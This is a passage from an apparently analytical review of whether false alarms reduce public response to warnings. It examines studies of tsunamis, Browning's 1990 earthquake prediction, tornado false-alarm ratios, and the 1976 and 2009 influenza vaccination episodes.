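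A simple correlation may also understate the effect. Everyone who has evacuated unnecessarily has evacuated at least once, so these people probably live in more dangerous places or worry more about storms than people who have never left. We would expect them to leave more often the next time. If they leave slightly less often instead, the wasted trip may have lowered their evacuation rate by more than six points. A fair test would compare them with equally cautious people who evacuated from a hurricane that did arrive.

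Taken together, the hurricane studies are hard to square with a large false-alarm effect but leave room for a modest one.

### Tsunami warnings

People can watch a hurricane approach for days, but a tsunami may give them only minutes or hours, and they may see nothing from the beach until the water arrives. Officials have long worried about false tsunami alarms. Mileti and colleagues summarize a 1969 study of Crescent City, California, and Hilo, Hawaii, which had both suffered major tsunamis. One difficulty it describes for local officials is keeping people willing to evacuate after repeated alerts with no disaster.

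On 28 February 2010, after a huge earthquake off Chile, Japanese authorities issued a tsunami warning for the country's whole Pacific coast. *Social Correspondences to Urge Residents to Evacuate at Tsunami Arrival* (Kanai and Katada, 2011) reports that few of the residents surveyed had evacuated. Most of those who did went home after the forecast arrival time, because no wave had come by then or the first wave was smaller than forecast.

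These evacuees treated the warning as a false alarm while it was still in force. This affects the response to the present warning, whereas the false alarms in Aesop's fable affect the response to a later one. The first wave of a tsunami is often not the largest, so someone who goes home after a small one may be returning to danger. Kanai and Katada suggest that the authorities should encourage people to feel relieved, rather than cheated, when a tsunami doesn't come after a warning.

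Just over a year later, on 11 March 2011, a much nearer earthquake sent a tsunami onto the north-east coast of Japan, and more than 18,000 people died or went missing. We can't tell from the 2010 survey whether that year's smaller-than-expected waves led people to stay too long in 2011, because it recorded only what residents did in February 2010. Residents in 2010 also had only the warning to go on, because the earthquake was on the other side of the Pacific, whereas in 2011 they had just felt violent shaking, which is itself a sign to evacuate.

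The 2011 forecast complicates matters further because it was far too low. The Japan Meteorological Agency first predicted waves of about three metres for Iwate and Fukushima and six for Miyagi, but the waves exceeded ten metres in many places. The agency raised its figures less than half an hour later, when people had little time left to act. Residents who trusted the first forecast completely had a reason to stay if their town's seawall was higher than three metres. On the graded scale that researchers proposed for tornadoes, this was an under-warned event, and trusting the warning too much could have led to deaths.

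If distrust left over from 2010 kept people at home, the agency should avoid forecasting waves that are too high, but if the low forecast falsely reassured them, the agency should lean towards higher forecasts. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to know what individual residents did in 2010, which forecast they heard in 2011 and when they left.

The next Pacific-wide test came on 30 July 2025, after an earthquake of magnitude 8.8 off Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula. Interaksyon's *Tsunami warnings are triggering mass evacuations across the Pacific* (2025) reports that forecasters expected waves of up to three metres on parts of the Japanese coast. The authorities told more than two million people there to evacuate, according to northern California's Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2025). The waves were smaller than first estimated.

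Many Japanese residents still hurried to higher ground, which the group partly attributes to memories of 2011. Players in the seasonal-forecast game also became more cautious after a disaster caught them unprepared. The underestimated 2011 disaster may have influenced the 2025 response more than repeated small waves did, though the response on a single day isn't enough to separate the two influences.

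In the rush to evacuate, one woman died when her car went over a cliff on the way to higher ground, ten people in Hokkaido were hurt, and eleven others suffered heat exhaustion in temperatures above 100°F. Anyone calculating how many false alarms to accept should count such deaths and injuries as well as lost working hours.

Residents again decided for themselves when the danger was over. Hasegawa and Takabatake (2026), in *Evacuation Behavior in the Absence of Ground Shaking*, surveyed 283 people in Shingu, a city on Japan's Pacific coast. The decision to go home depended heavily on people's own judgment and on what they saw others doing, and much less on an official all-clear. The authorities kept some advisories in place longer than most people will wait on a hill in summer because of a wave they can't see. The Asia Business Daily's *Japan Lifts All Tsunami Advisories Issued After Kamchatka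 Earthquake* reports that the first advisory came at about 8:37 in the morning and the last ended at 4:30 the following afternoon, almost 32 hours later.

In Hawaii some people were soon calling the warning a case of "crying wolf". A commentary in Civil Beat (2025) attributes this to how officials issued the warning. Sirens and evacuation orders covered the whole state, although the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center had provided guidance for separate regions, and some southern shores saw no surge. The closures and evacuations were already in full effect by the time officials downgraded the warning to an advisory. The commentary raises the concern that people may not respond when a much larger tsunami comes, which can be tested only by how they behave in a later warning.

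If the criticism is fair, the warning was right about the ocean but covered too much land. The Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group calls the result over-evacuation, when people leave places the water would not have reached. A tornado warning that covers three counties has a similar problem. More detailed maps could reduce over-evacuation without delaying warnings to the people at risk.

### Iben Browning's earthquake

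Hurricane and tsunami warnings come from agencies with a long public record. In 1990, millions of Americans heard an earthquake prediction from one man, Iben Browning, a business consultant and climatologist in New Mexico. His prediction is closer in form to many forecasts about AI than an official storm warning is. The Christian Science Monitor's *Not Even Once in a Blue Moon* reports that he gave a 50% chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6.5 to 7.5 around New Madrid, Missouri, between 1 and 5 December. Browning thought the alignment of the sun and moon would strain the fault.

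Earthquake geologists generally dismissed the idea, but reporters made it famous. Indiana University Media School's *How the media covered the “earthquake”* traces the story to a short item in a Memphis newspaper in November 1989 that credited Browning with predicting that October's earthquake near San Francisco. For the next year, newspapers and television stations across the middle of the country covered the prediction, the preparations and the parties. No earthquake occurred on the predicted dates.

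L. Erwin Atwood and Ann Marie Major used the episode to test the false-alarm hypothesis in *Exploring the "Cry Wolf" Hypothesis* (1998). They questioned the same people before and after the prediction failed. Mileti and colleagues report that 46.7% of these people said afterwards they would pay less attention to a future earthquake prediction, and 16.7% said they would pay more. Atwood and Major concluded that the failed prediction had produced a false-alarm effect, as the cancelled threats had in laboratory experiments.

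This result is much clearer than anything from the hurricanes, but the panel described how much attention they expected to pay, and people often misjudge what they will do in an emergency. Mileti and colleagues list the study as evidence that people become less likely to "believe and respond to warning messages", which goes beyond what the panel said. Dow and Cutter looked at whether people left home, and found little sign of the effect.

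The panel may also have been reasoning well. Suppose a listener had thought Browning was equally likely to have a method that was right half the time or no method. By Bayes' rule, one failure should lower her belief in the method from 50% to 33%. A listener who had believed the geologists would have started near zero, so the failure should barely have changed her belief. In both cases, it is sensible to pay less attention to the next prediction of this kind. It would be a mistake only to discount a warning from seismologists, who had rejected Browning's prediction, in the same way. The phrase "a future earthquake prediction" could refer to either kind.

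Other surveys suggest the failed prediction may have affected how people saw the earthquake risk in general. The Southeast Missourian describes four surveys by a researcher named Farley, who polled residents of St. Louis and two towns nearer the fault. In October 1990, about six weeks before the predicted date, 51% of 582 people rated an earthquake within 10 to 15 years as "very likely". The share had fallen to 34.6% by the following February.

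A quiet week in December is almost no evidence about earthquake risk over the next 15 years, so people who changed their minds because of it were making an error that could leave them less prepared. But a year of alarming publicity had probably pushed the October figure up, and some of the fall may have been people returning to what they thought before they had heard of Browning. A survey from 1988 or 1989 would have shown how much of the fall this explained.

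Atwood and Major found that news coverage had contributed substantially to the false-alarm effect, but that the public did not blame the media for it. In *Changes in media credibility when a predicted disaster doesn't happen*, Major and Atwood (1997) found that after the earthquake prediction failed, some people considered the news reports less believable, while others found them more believable or did not change their view. The media thus kept much of their credibility, although nearly half of the panel were ready to pay less attention to whoever made the next prediction.

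## Tornado warnings: four studies that disagree

Tornado warnings are far more common than hurricane evacuation orders, which a coastal town may receive only a few times in a decade. Researchers can use official records to calculate a false alarm ratio for almost every county in the tornado-prone parts of the United States, then test whether people respond less where more of the warnings have been false. Trainor and colleagues note that much of the earlier hazard research had found no false-alarm effect. Between 2009 and 2019, three groups of researchers reported one for tornado warnings and a fourth found none.

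### More deaths where more warnings are false

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared casualties from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false alarm ratios. They used regression to estimate how the ratio related to casualties while holding constant other measured factors, such as the tornado's strength and the length of advance warning. When the local ratio was one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical gap between an area and the average), they estimated 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. The effect appeared whichever area and period they used to calculate the ratio. They also estimated that the fall in the national ratio over those years had reduced deaths by 4% to 11%.

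Casualty records don't depend on what people remember or are willing to admit. But they don't show whether the victims had ignored a warning, so Trainor and colleagues describe this evidence as indirect. If ignored warnings fully explain the rise in deaths, behaviour must have changed a lot. As an invented example, suppose that half of the people in a tornado's path take shelter, and that sheltering removes 80% of the risk of dying. The share who shelter would have to fall from 50% to 41% for deaths to rise by 12%, and to 28% for deaths to rise by 29%. A drop of that size ought to show up when researchers ask people what they did.

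Differences between places could also produce the extra deaths without anyone ignoring a warning. Cho and Kurdzo (2019), in *Weather Radar Network Benefit Model for Tornadoes*, point out that the false alarm ratio depends on the time of day, population density and how often tornadoes occur. Each of these could also affect the death toll. At night, for example, tornadoes are hard to see and many people are asleep. Cho and Kurdzo also found that forecasters issue more false alarms and miss more tornadoes where radar coverage is poor. Researchers can control only for what they have measured, and places with high false alarm ratios may be dangerous in ways that haven't been recorded.

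Deaths are also so rare that a few storms can strongly affect the result. Of the 27,761 tornadoes that Cho and Kurdzo counted from 1998 to 2017, only 190 were in the two most violent categories, and one of those can kill dozens of people. If several happened to strike areas with high false-alarm ratios, the effect of false alarms would look larger than it is.

### From perceived errors to lost trust

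*False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) tested Breznitz's proposal that errors reduce credibility and that lost credibility reduces compliance. The data came from a September 2012 internet survey of 4,006 people in tornado-prone regions (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2013, an earlier conference paper with the same title). People who thought their local warnings were less accurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and those who trusted it less were less likely to say they would protect themselves in response to a hypothetical warning.

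Both steps fit the false-alarm hypothesis, but their combined effect can still be small. Suppose perceived accuracy had a correlation of 0.3 with trust, and trust had a correlation of 0.3 with intended action. If perceived accuracy affected intended action only through trust, the correlation between them would be 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09, which is not much larger than the average correlation in the hurricane studies that Huang reviewed.

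The survey also can't show whether the distrust or the memory of errors came first. People who already distrust a government agency may remember its mistakes more readily, as seems to happen with residents' ratings of false alarms. The errors also included missed tornadoes as well as false alarms. If misses cause much of the distrust, forecasters who raise their warning threshold to avoid false alarms could increase it.

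### What people did when the warning came

Within about a month of each of 17 weather events, Trainor and colleagues asked residents whether they had done nothing, looked for more information, protected their property or taken shelter. They compared the answers with each place's official false alarm ratio, averaged over three years including the year of the event.

People were less likely to act where the ratio was higher. With each extra percentage point, the log odds of taking any action were 0.020 lower, and those of sheltering rather than doing nothing were 0.049 lower. A ratio ten points higher therefore went with 18% lower odds of taking any action (the number of people who act for each person who doesn't) and 39% lower odds of sheltering. For example, the share of residents taking any action would fall from 50% to 45%. Among those who either shelter or do nothing, the share sheltering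 would fall from 50% to 38%.

As far as the researchers knew, this was the first quantitative evidence of a direct link between the official ratio and protective behaviour, and they urged significant caution in interpreting it. Caution is warranted because everyone in a county shares one ratio and one storm, so the telephone survey has at most 17 separate values of the ratio, however many people responded. The regressions also seem to have left out more than half of the 804 respondents, probably because of unanswered questions. The reported measures of fit imply that the analysis of whether people took any protective action included only about 370 people, and the analysis of sheltering about 320.

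The published margins of error appear to treat these people's answers as independent. If answers within a place had a correlation of just 0.1, the true margins would be about 1.7 times as wide. The result for taking any action at all could then easily be due to chance, though the result for sheltering would probably still hold.

A more serious problem is that the storm people were asked about could change their county's false-alarm ratio. In a county with four warnings in three years, the first three of them false, the ratio is 75% if the fourth brings a tornado and 100% if it doesn't. Residents are more likely to shelter when they can see or hear a tornado, or when television is showing one in the next town. A real tornado could therefore both lower the ratio and lead more people to shelter, even if nobody cared about earlier false alarms. The analysis didn't account for the storm's strength,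 although three of the 17 places had tornadoes in the second most violent category and two had only a false alarm.

For *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), Lim, Liu and Egnoto ran four online surveys in twelve southeastern states in July and August 2016. After removing careless or incomplete answers, they had 4,049 respondents, including 995 in mobile homes. They matched each person's postcode to the county's false alarm ratio over the previous five years, then looked at whether people who had received a tornado alert had responded, for example by collecting supplies or going to a safe place. Neither the ratio nor the number of warnings in the county predicted what people had done.

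A result that could be due to chance doesn't rule out an effect, because the survey might have been too small to detect one. The table therefore converts both groups' published results to the same unit, the change in the odds of acting when the official ratio is ten points higher. The last column gives approximate 95% confidence intervals, based on the published margins of error.

| Survey and response | Change in odds | 95% interval |
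|---|---|---|
| 17 events, 2008–2010: any protective action | −18% | −29% to −6% |
| 17 events, 2008–2010: sheltering instead of doing nothing | −39% | −52% to −22% |
| Southeast, 2016, surveys 1 and 2: any action | +6% | −3% to +15% |
| Southeast, 2016, surveys 3 and 4: any action | +3% | −6% to +13% |

The southeastern surveys could have detected an effect as large as the 18% fall, but their results suggest that any effect was much smaller. So the two groups really disagree, unless differences in the places, the questions or the ratios explain the gap.

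### People who report more false alarms

The two groups also disagree about the effect of perceived false alarms. Trainor and colleagues found no detectable link between how frequent people thought false alarms were and whether they acted, but their estimate was imprecise. People who rated the frequency as medium rather than low could have had odds of acting anywhere from about a quarter lower to 80% higher.

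Lim and colleagues found that people in the Southeast who perceived more false alarms were more likely to have acted, with about 8% higher odds for each ten points on a 100-point scale. People who thought alerts were more accurate were also more likely to have acted, with about 17% to 19% higher odds for each ten points.

The two ratings had almost no correlation with each other, which makes it less odd that both were associated with more protective action. As in the telephone survey, the question was about frequency, so someone who receives many warnings could truthfully report frequent false alarms and still consider most alerts accurate. Taking shelter could also make people more aware of false alarms, since a family that ignored a warning may never find out that no tornado came. Either possibility makes the result poor evidence that false alarms make people more careful, and Lim and colleagues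 themselves call it puzzling. They cite a survey of Nebraska undergraduates in which people who perceived a higher false alarm ratio were less likely to seek shelter.

In the southeastern surveys, 57.9% of respondents said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, but 44.3% said it would make them more critical, so some must have agreed with both statements. Respondents also reported much more relief and gratitude when a warning proved false than while it was in force, and no more anger.

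When asked why they had not acted on a warning, 1,341 people said they hadn't believed the storm was a threat, and 459 said they hadn't believed the alert was accurate. Another 868 said a previous experience had suggested they weren't in danger. Some of those experiences were probably false alarms or near misses, so asking people whether they believe a warning may miss part of the effect.

### Testing the explanations

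The studies may disagree because casualties and survey answers measure different things. People who know they should have sheltered may say that they did, which would hide a false-alarm effect that appears in the death toll. But Trainor and colleagues also relied on people's own accounts and found an effect, so the choice of measure can't explain the whole disagreement.

The range of ratios might matter more. In the southeastern surveys, the average county ratio was about 87% or 88%, and about 30% of respondents lived in counties where every tornado warning had been false. Researchers can't learn much about how a ratio of 40% differs from one of 70% by studying places where nearly all the ratios are high. Still, the ratios varied enough to give the fairly narrow intervals in the table. A limited range explains the missing effect only if people stop reacting to further false alarms once most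 warnings are false. That would be strange if they were reasoning about the danger, because a rise from 90% to 100% lowers the chance of a tornado after a warning from one in ten to zero.

A false-alarm ratio of 100% can also result from having few warnings. If each warning has a 75% chance of being false, a county with three warnings has a 42% chance that all three are false. Its residents would then have heard three false alarms, while a county with 20 false alarms and five hits would have a ratio of only 80%. If people respond less to warnings as the number of false alarms grows, the ratio could rank these counties in the wrong order.

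Differences in memory probably explain some of the gap. Trainor and colleagues called people within weeks of the storm, when they could still describe it in detail. Lim and colleagues asked about a past tornado that might have been years earlier, so some of the false alarms in their five-year ratio may have come after the action they were trying to explain. Errors like these tend to make a real effect look smaller. But people interviewed just after a destructive tornado may exaggerate how quickly they sheltered, and the same tornado would have lowered the county's false alarm ratio. Together, these would make the effect look too large in the telephone survey.

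Perhaps southeastern residents respond differently from other Americans. Tornadoes killed 252 people in Alabama on 27 April 2011, and memories of that day could have kept people responsive to warnings in 2016 despite any false alarms since. But most American tornado deaths occur in the Southeast, so if false alarms had no effect on people there, the large effect on deaths that Simmons and Sutter found nationally would be hard to explain, unless people in the region had changed since 2004. Also, nearly a third of the 2016 respondents lived in Florida, which is better known for hurricanes.

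Confounding by place seems the best explanation. Some other feature of a county may affect both its false-alarm ratio and its residents' behaviour or death toll. Simmons and Sutter relied on differences in the ratio across the country, and Trainor and colleagues compared 17 places in eleven states. Lim and colleagues included each person's state in their regression, so they were mostly comparing counties within the same state, which share much of their climate, housing and emergency planning. The effect appeared when researchers compared distant places and disappeared when they compared nearby ones, as we would expect if the ratio partly reflected other differences between places. This isn't proof, because the surveys also differed in other ways, and the southeastern counties may differ too much from the places where false alarms matter.

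### A ratio that people do not notice

Residents have little idea how common false alarms are, which is puzzling if false alarms change their behaviour. In the southeastern surveys, the average rating of false alarms was 39 out of 100, and the correlation between people's ratings and their county's actual false alarm ratio was about 0.01. Ripberger and colleagues, however, found that perceptions of accuracy partly reflected the real record of warnings and tornadoes, along with several other influences.

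A household could hardly learn the ratio from its own experience. The Weather Network's *Why people ignore severe weather warnings (or do they?)* quotes researcher Klockow-McClain as saying that even when a tornado occurs, it touches less than 1% of the warned area. If about 30% of warnings come true, a house under a warning has less than a 0.3% chance of being hit. Counties in the southeastern surveys averaged about two and a half warnings a year. At that rate, a household would wait more than 130 years, on average, for a warned tornado to hit its home.

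Even someone who looked up the outcome of every warning would need about 75 warnings to see clearly that a ten-point difference between counties' false-alarm ratios was more than chance. At two and a half warnings a year, that would take about 30 years.

People who can't say how many warnings were false may still feel less urgency at the next siren if they have gone to the basement several times for nothing. The survey questions may also have been too crude to detect what people had learned.

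The effect could also pass through other people. Klockow-McClain told The Weather Network that after the 2011 tornadoes, researchers found that people often acted on a gut feeling or on the wording or composure of a local weather reporter. A reporter who has covered dozens of false alarms might sound calmer about the next warning, and viewers might respond to that calm without knowing about the earlier false alarms. Employers, schools and neighbours could pass on the same attitude. This could explain why behaviour is linked to the official false-alarm ratio even if almost nobody knows the ratio, but no one has shown that it does.

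These explanations lead to different predictions. If people learn from false alarms they have experienced themselves, newcomers to a county with many false alarms should be more likely to shelter than long-standing residents. If people are influenced by reporters, newcomers should soon behave like their neighbours, and the effect should follow the boundaries of television markets. If the false-alarm ratio is only a sign of other differences between places, changing it in one place should not affect how people there respond.

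Researchers could test the last of these by comparing how people in the same places responded before and after a change in warning practice, which would remove most of the effect of lasting differences between places. On 1 October 2007, forecasters switched from warning whole counties to warning smaller areas drawn around each storm. According to Cho and Kurdzo, the average warned area shrank to about 40% of its former size. Many households must have heard fewer warnings for storms that were never going to reach them. The official false-alarm ratio could still rise, because a tornado at the far end of the county no longer made a warning correct.

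The switch may also explain part of the disagreement. Simmons and Sutter studied only tornadoes from before it, when a false alarm disturbed an entire county, while the two surveys of what people did came after it. False alarms could have done more harm under the old system than they do now.

Newer research has not settled the question for tornadoes. *Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions* uses 419 survey responses about a 2023 tropical storm in Japan to study how perceived false alarms affect protective action during heavy-rain warnings, and how that effect varies from person to person. This addresses cause and effect more directly than a simple correlation would. But the study concerns perceptions, which in the American surveys were only weakly related to the official false alarm ratio, and people have much longer to respond to rising water than to a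 tornado.

### Whether forecasters should warn less often

Lim and colleagues found no clear evidence that false alarms make the public complacent, so they advise forecasters who are undecided about a tornado warning to issue it. Simmons, however, told The Christian Science Monitor that reducing false alarms had merit, despite the risk of missing storms or giving people less time to take cover (*Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*).

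Simmons's own research with Sutter gives only limited support for a higher threshold. They estimated that false alarms and the length of advance warning had about equally large effects on casualties. They concluded that the National Weather Service could not save lives on balance by accepting more misses in return for fewer false alarms, or the reverse. If they are right about the size of the false-alarm effect, better radar and better science would save lives in two ways, by giving people earlier warnings and by making them more willing to act on them.

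## Public-health alarms and suspicion of the warner's motives

After an epidemic warning, officials may ask people to accept a vaccine that has side effects, and vaccine makers profit. Tornado forecasters, by contrast, gain nothing when people take shelter, and sheltering rarely hurts anyone. If the epidemic is mild or never comes, people may doubt the warner's motives as well as the warner's skill, and they may remember the harm the response did. Both happened after influenza warnings in 1976 and 2009.

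### The swine flu vaccinations of 1976

In February 1976, laboratories found an unfamiliar influenza virus in sick recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. It resembled the virus of the 1918 pandemic, and blood tests indicated that more than 200 recruits had caught it from one another. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) gives an insider's account of what followed. David Sencer was then director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal agency that proposed the vaccinations.

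In March the government's vaccine advisers concluded that a pandemic was possible. People under 50 had no antibodies to the virus, and for once there was time to make a vaccine before the next flu season. The decision was urgent because manufacturers grew vaccine in fertilized eggs and would soon slaughter the roosters needed to fertilize them. A memo to the health secretary applied the cost-loss rule, arguing that the government "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". President Gerald Ford then announced a program to vaccinate every American. The advisers had said only that a pandemic was possible, but a program that large suggests that it was closer to certain.

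One adviser wanted to stockpile the vaccine instead of giving it. Preparing a stockpile would have cost nearly as much, but it would have harmed nobody if the virus disappeared. Other officials feared that once the virus began to spread, it would move faster than any vaccination campaign.

The program vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks, and nobody found the virus spreading. Doctors found an apparent excess of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, among vaccinated people, and officials suspended the program on 16 December. *Vaccine Hesitancy* puts the excess at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 450 cases, though it notes that later studies disagreed about the risk. A National Academies committee later concluded that the evidence favoured a causal link in adults.

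A side effect like this counts as a cost in the cost-loss rule. Suppose a pandemic would have done equally serious harm to one unvaccinated person in 1,000, and the vaccine would have prevented all of it. With the nerve disorder as the only cost, vaccination was worthwhile if the chance of a pandemic was above 1%. Officials couldn't have made this calculation in March 1976, because earlier flu vaccines had given no sign of the risk.

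People suspected the government's motives before anyone knew about the side effect. In August, older men who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia died of an illness that looked like influenza. Investigators ruled out influenza within days, but some commentators thought the government was using the deaths to promote its program. Vaccine makers refused to release their product until the government agreed to cover injury claims, and Sencer and Millar believe this made the public think something was wrong with the vaccine. After the suspension, a *New York Times* article blamed "political expediency" and the self-interest of health officials. Sencer and Millar concede that Ford's prominent role, including pictures of him being vaccinated, made the program look political.

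Sencer and Millar defend the decision to put public protection first, arguing that the benefits would have far outweighed the risk if the virus had spread. They were defending their own work, and the new health secretary had dismissed Sencer in February 1977. The secretary also commissioned the inquiry published as *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), whose summary describes a "progressive loss of credibility for public health authorities". *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza*, a modelling study, goes further and refers to sustained effects on people's willingness to seek vaccines.

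These are historical judgments, which are weaker evidence than a survey of the same people before and after the program. Even a measured fall in vaccination would be hard to interpret, because people had two reasons to refuse the next vaccine: the pandemic had not come, and the vaccine had injured some recipients. Only reluctance caused by the first reason would be a false-alarm effect.

### The charge against the World Health Organization

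In April 2009 a new influenza virus, known as swine flu, appeared in Mexico and the United States. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic on 11 June, by which time 74 countries and territories had confirmed cases. Most people who caught the virus had a mild illness, and many governments were left with more vaccine than people wanted.

The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly took up the complaints in a motion entitled "Faked pandemics", which led to a report by the British politician Paul Flynn. *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (Flynn, 2010) set out the grounds for suspicion. Several European governments had signed "sleeping contracts" to buy vaccine if WHO declared a pandemic, so WHO's decision could directly trigger sales. WHO took advice on that decision from an Emergency Committee whose members it refused to name, so Flynn could not check whether any of them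 had worked for vaccine makers.

WHO had also changed its description of a pandemic. Until May 2009 it stated on its website that influenza pandemics caused "enormous numbers of deaths and illness", but it then revised the text to say they could be mild or severe. WHO replied that its formal definition had always depended on how widely a disease spread, and that the old web page was a mistake.

If WHO was right about the definition, its declaration was a warning about spread and wasn't a false alarm. By April 2010 the virus had reached more than 214 countries and territories. Laboratories had confirmed almost 18,000 deaths, and they test only some of the people who die. But anyone who had read the old web page would have expected a catastrophe, so WHO's own wording helped make the declaration an apparent false alarm for those readers.

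The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe adopted its resolution *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic* on 24 June 2010. The vote was 60 to one, with one abstention, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *WHO flu misconduct debate polarising as independent review advances* (2010). The assembly regretted that WHO had not revised its position despite "overwhelming evidence" that it had vastly overestimated the pandemic's seriousness. It said that secrecy had "generated concerns" about industry influence, but did not say that such influence had occurred. It also predicted that confidence in health institutions would drop, with possibly disastrous results in a worse pandemic.

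### The independent review

WHO's director-general had already proposed an outside review. Its chair, Harvey Fineberg, had co-written the inquiry into the 1976 program. The committee's report, WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011), found no evidence of malfeasance and no sign that commercial interests had influenced, or tried to influence, WHO's advice or decisions. It noted that no critic had produced direct evidence that they had.

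The committee answered the charge of exaggeration by saying that critics should judge WHO by what it knew at the time. Of 899 patients admitted to hospital in Mexico by 1 June 2009, 58 became critically ill, and 41% of those 58 died. That August, advisers to the US president described a possible scenario in which 30,000 to 90,000 Americans would die. The middle of that range was about five times the later estimate of the actual toll. Even so, the risk of death was seven times as high as in an ordinary flu season for children, and twelve times as high for working-age adults.

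WHO commissioned this review of its own conduct, which is a reason for caution, but the committee heard testimony in public and had unrestricted access to internal documents. It still couldn't rule out subtler influence. An adviser who has worked with vaccine makers for years may sincerely overrate the need for vaccine, and a search of documents would not reveal that. The committee's best argument is that WHO waited to declare a pandemic until the virus was undeniably spreading through communities in several regions, whereas an organisation that wanted to trigger the contracts had reason to declare one sooner.

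WHO's review committee agreed with much of the criticism of WHO's secrecy. Five members of the Emergency Committee and one adviser had declared possible conflicts of interest. WHO decided that none was serious enough to exclude anyone, but it published the names and interests only when it declared the pandemic over in August 2010. The review committee thought that the secrecy, which was meant to protect members from outside pressure, had made WHO look as if it had something to hide. It made the same point about the web pages, which WHO had changed without notice or explanation.

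WHO also lacked a way to say that a pandemic was widespread but mild. Klaus Stöhr, who led its pandemic planning until 2007, said the plans had always assumed a severe event. By moving to the highest alert level, WHO was therefore telling governments to carry out those plans, regardless of how severe the virus was. The review committee also criticised the lack of a consistent measure of severity.

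Bayes' rule shows how much a mild outcome should add to suspicion of the warner. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the pandemics declared by honest advisers turn out to be severe, compared with one in ten of those declared by advisers who want to sell vaccine. One mild pandemic then multiplies the odds that the advisers are dishonest by 0.9 / 0.5, or 1.8. A listener who thought dishonesty 10% likely should now think it 17% likely, and one who began at 40% should now be at 55%. Publishing the advisers' interests at the start would have given both listeners better evidence than the outcome did. Critics now similarly accuse AI companies of profiting from alarm about their own products.

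### Trust and vaccination after 2009

Bangerter, Krings and colleagues (2012), in *Longitudinal Investigation of Public Trust in Institutions*, measured trust before and after the pandemic. They happened to mail a survey about bird flu to people in French-speaking Switzerland in spring 2009, just as the new virus appeared. A year later they questioned the same people again, and 602 answered both times. Trust had fallen in seven of the eight institutions, most of all in WHO, the pharmaceutical industry and medical organisations. Medical organisations and WHO were still the two most trusted.

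In the second survey, half the respondents rated how the institutions had handled the new virus, while the other half rated how they had handled bird flu, as everyone had in the first survey. The two groups gave similar ratings, which suggests that disappointment over one disease had carried over to another, as the false-alarm hypothesis would predict.

The survey had no comparison group, so it can't show why trust fell. The reason might have been the outbreak's mild outcome, the vaccine or the reports about conflicts of interest. Some of the fall may have been the end of a temporary rise, because the 152 people who first answered after the outbreak began were slightly more trusting than the others, and their trust then fell by more. But trust also fell among the other 450, who had first answered before the outbreak, so a temporary rise can't explain the whole fall. The Council of Europe's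 resolution probably wasn't a cause, because the second survey ran from March to June 2010 and the assembly voted in late June. Bangerter and colleagues distinguish doubts about competence from doubts about motives, but their trust question didn't separate the two.

Most people chose whether to be vaccinated in 2009 before they knew how the pandemic would turn out, so their choices, though sometimes taken as evidence of lost trust, could not have been a reaction to the outcome. Schwarzinger, Flicoteaux and colleagues (2010), in *Low Acceptability of A/H1N1 Pandemic Vaccination in French Adult Population*, surveyed 2,253 adults in November 2009 and found that only 17% had received the pandemic vaccine or intended to. About 8% of the French population was eventually vaccinated, according to *Vaccine hesitancy among general practitioners in Southern France and their reluctant trust*, which describes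 a heated argument at the time about cost, alarmist messages, advisers' interests and vaccine safety.

The response also differed greatly between countries that had heard the same declaration from WHO. *Attitudes of the General Public and General Practitioners in Five Countries* (Blank, Bonnelye and colleagues, 2012) surveyed adults around the turn of the year and found that 41% of Americans had received the pandemic vaccine, compared with 11% to 13% of people in Germany, France, China and Mexico. National conditions, including what each government said and how easily people could get vaccinated, evidently mattered a great deal.

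Vaccination against ordinary seasonal flu is a better test, since people had to decide on it again every year after the pandemic. *Trends in seasonal influenza vaccine coverage of target groups in France* reports that uptake rose by 5% to 9% in five of eight at-risk groups during the pandemic. It then fell in most groups the following season and stayed fairly stable for several years. The study suggests that the controversy may partly explain the fall. But officials urged people to get both vaccines during the pandemic, so uptake could also have fallen because that encouragement stopped.

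As in 1976, the vaccine did some harm. Sweden recommended Pandemrix, one of the pandemic vaccines, to its whole population. *A Dialogue about Vaccine Side Effects* reports that the state has attributed about 440 cases of narcolepsy, a lasting disorder that causes sudden and excessive sleepiness, to the vaccine. The Swedish authorities estimate that mass vaccination saved about 60 lives. The benefit would have been much larger relative to the harm if the virus had been more dangerous, but the affected families have a grievance that a tornado warning could not have given them, because the harm came from following official advice.

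*Past and Present Vaccinations in Sweden* puts the country's vaccination rates above 97% and describes great public trust in the vaccination program. If harm of this kind destroyed trust in health authorities generally, we would expect to see that in Sweden. But routine vaccines have a long record that a pandemic vaccine lacks, so a Swedish parent could accept them and still refuse the next emergency vaccine.

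### The missing link to COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic was the severe pandemic that the Council of Europe's assembly had worried about, but nobody seems to have tested directly whether the events of 2009 weakened the response to it. Nair and Wales (2022) come closest in *Seasonal and 2009 Pandemic H1N1 Vaccine Acceptance as a Predictor for COVID-19*. They surveyed 101 adults in a clinic waiting room in Albany County, New York, before COVID-19 vaccines became widely available. Of those who said they hadn't had the 2009 vaccine, 92.9% didn't plan to get a COVID-19 vaccine either.

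This probably shows mainly that people who refuse one vaccine tend to refuse others. Someone who has distrusted vaccines since childhood would have turned down both, whether the 2009 pandemic was mild or severe. To find a false-alarm effect, researchers would need to compare people who had similar views before 2009 but different experiences of that pandemic.

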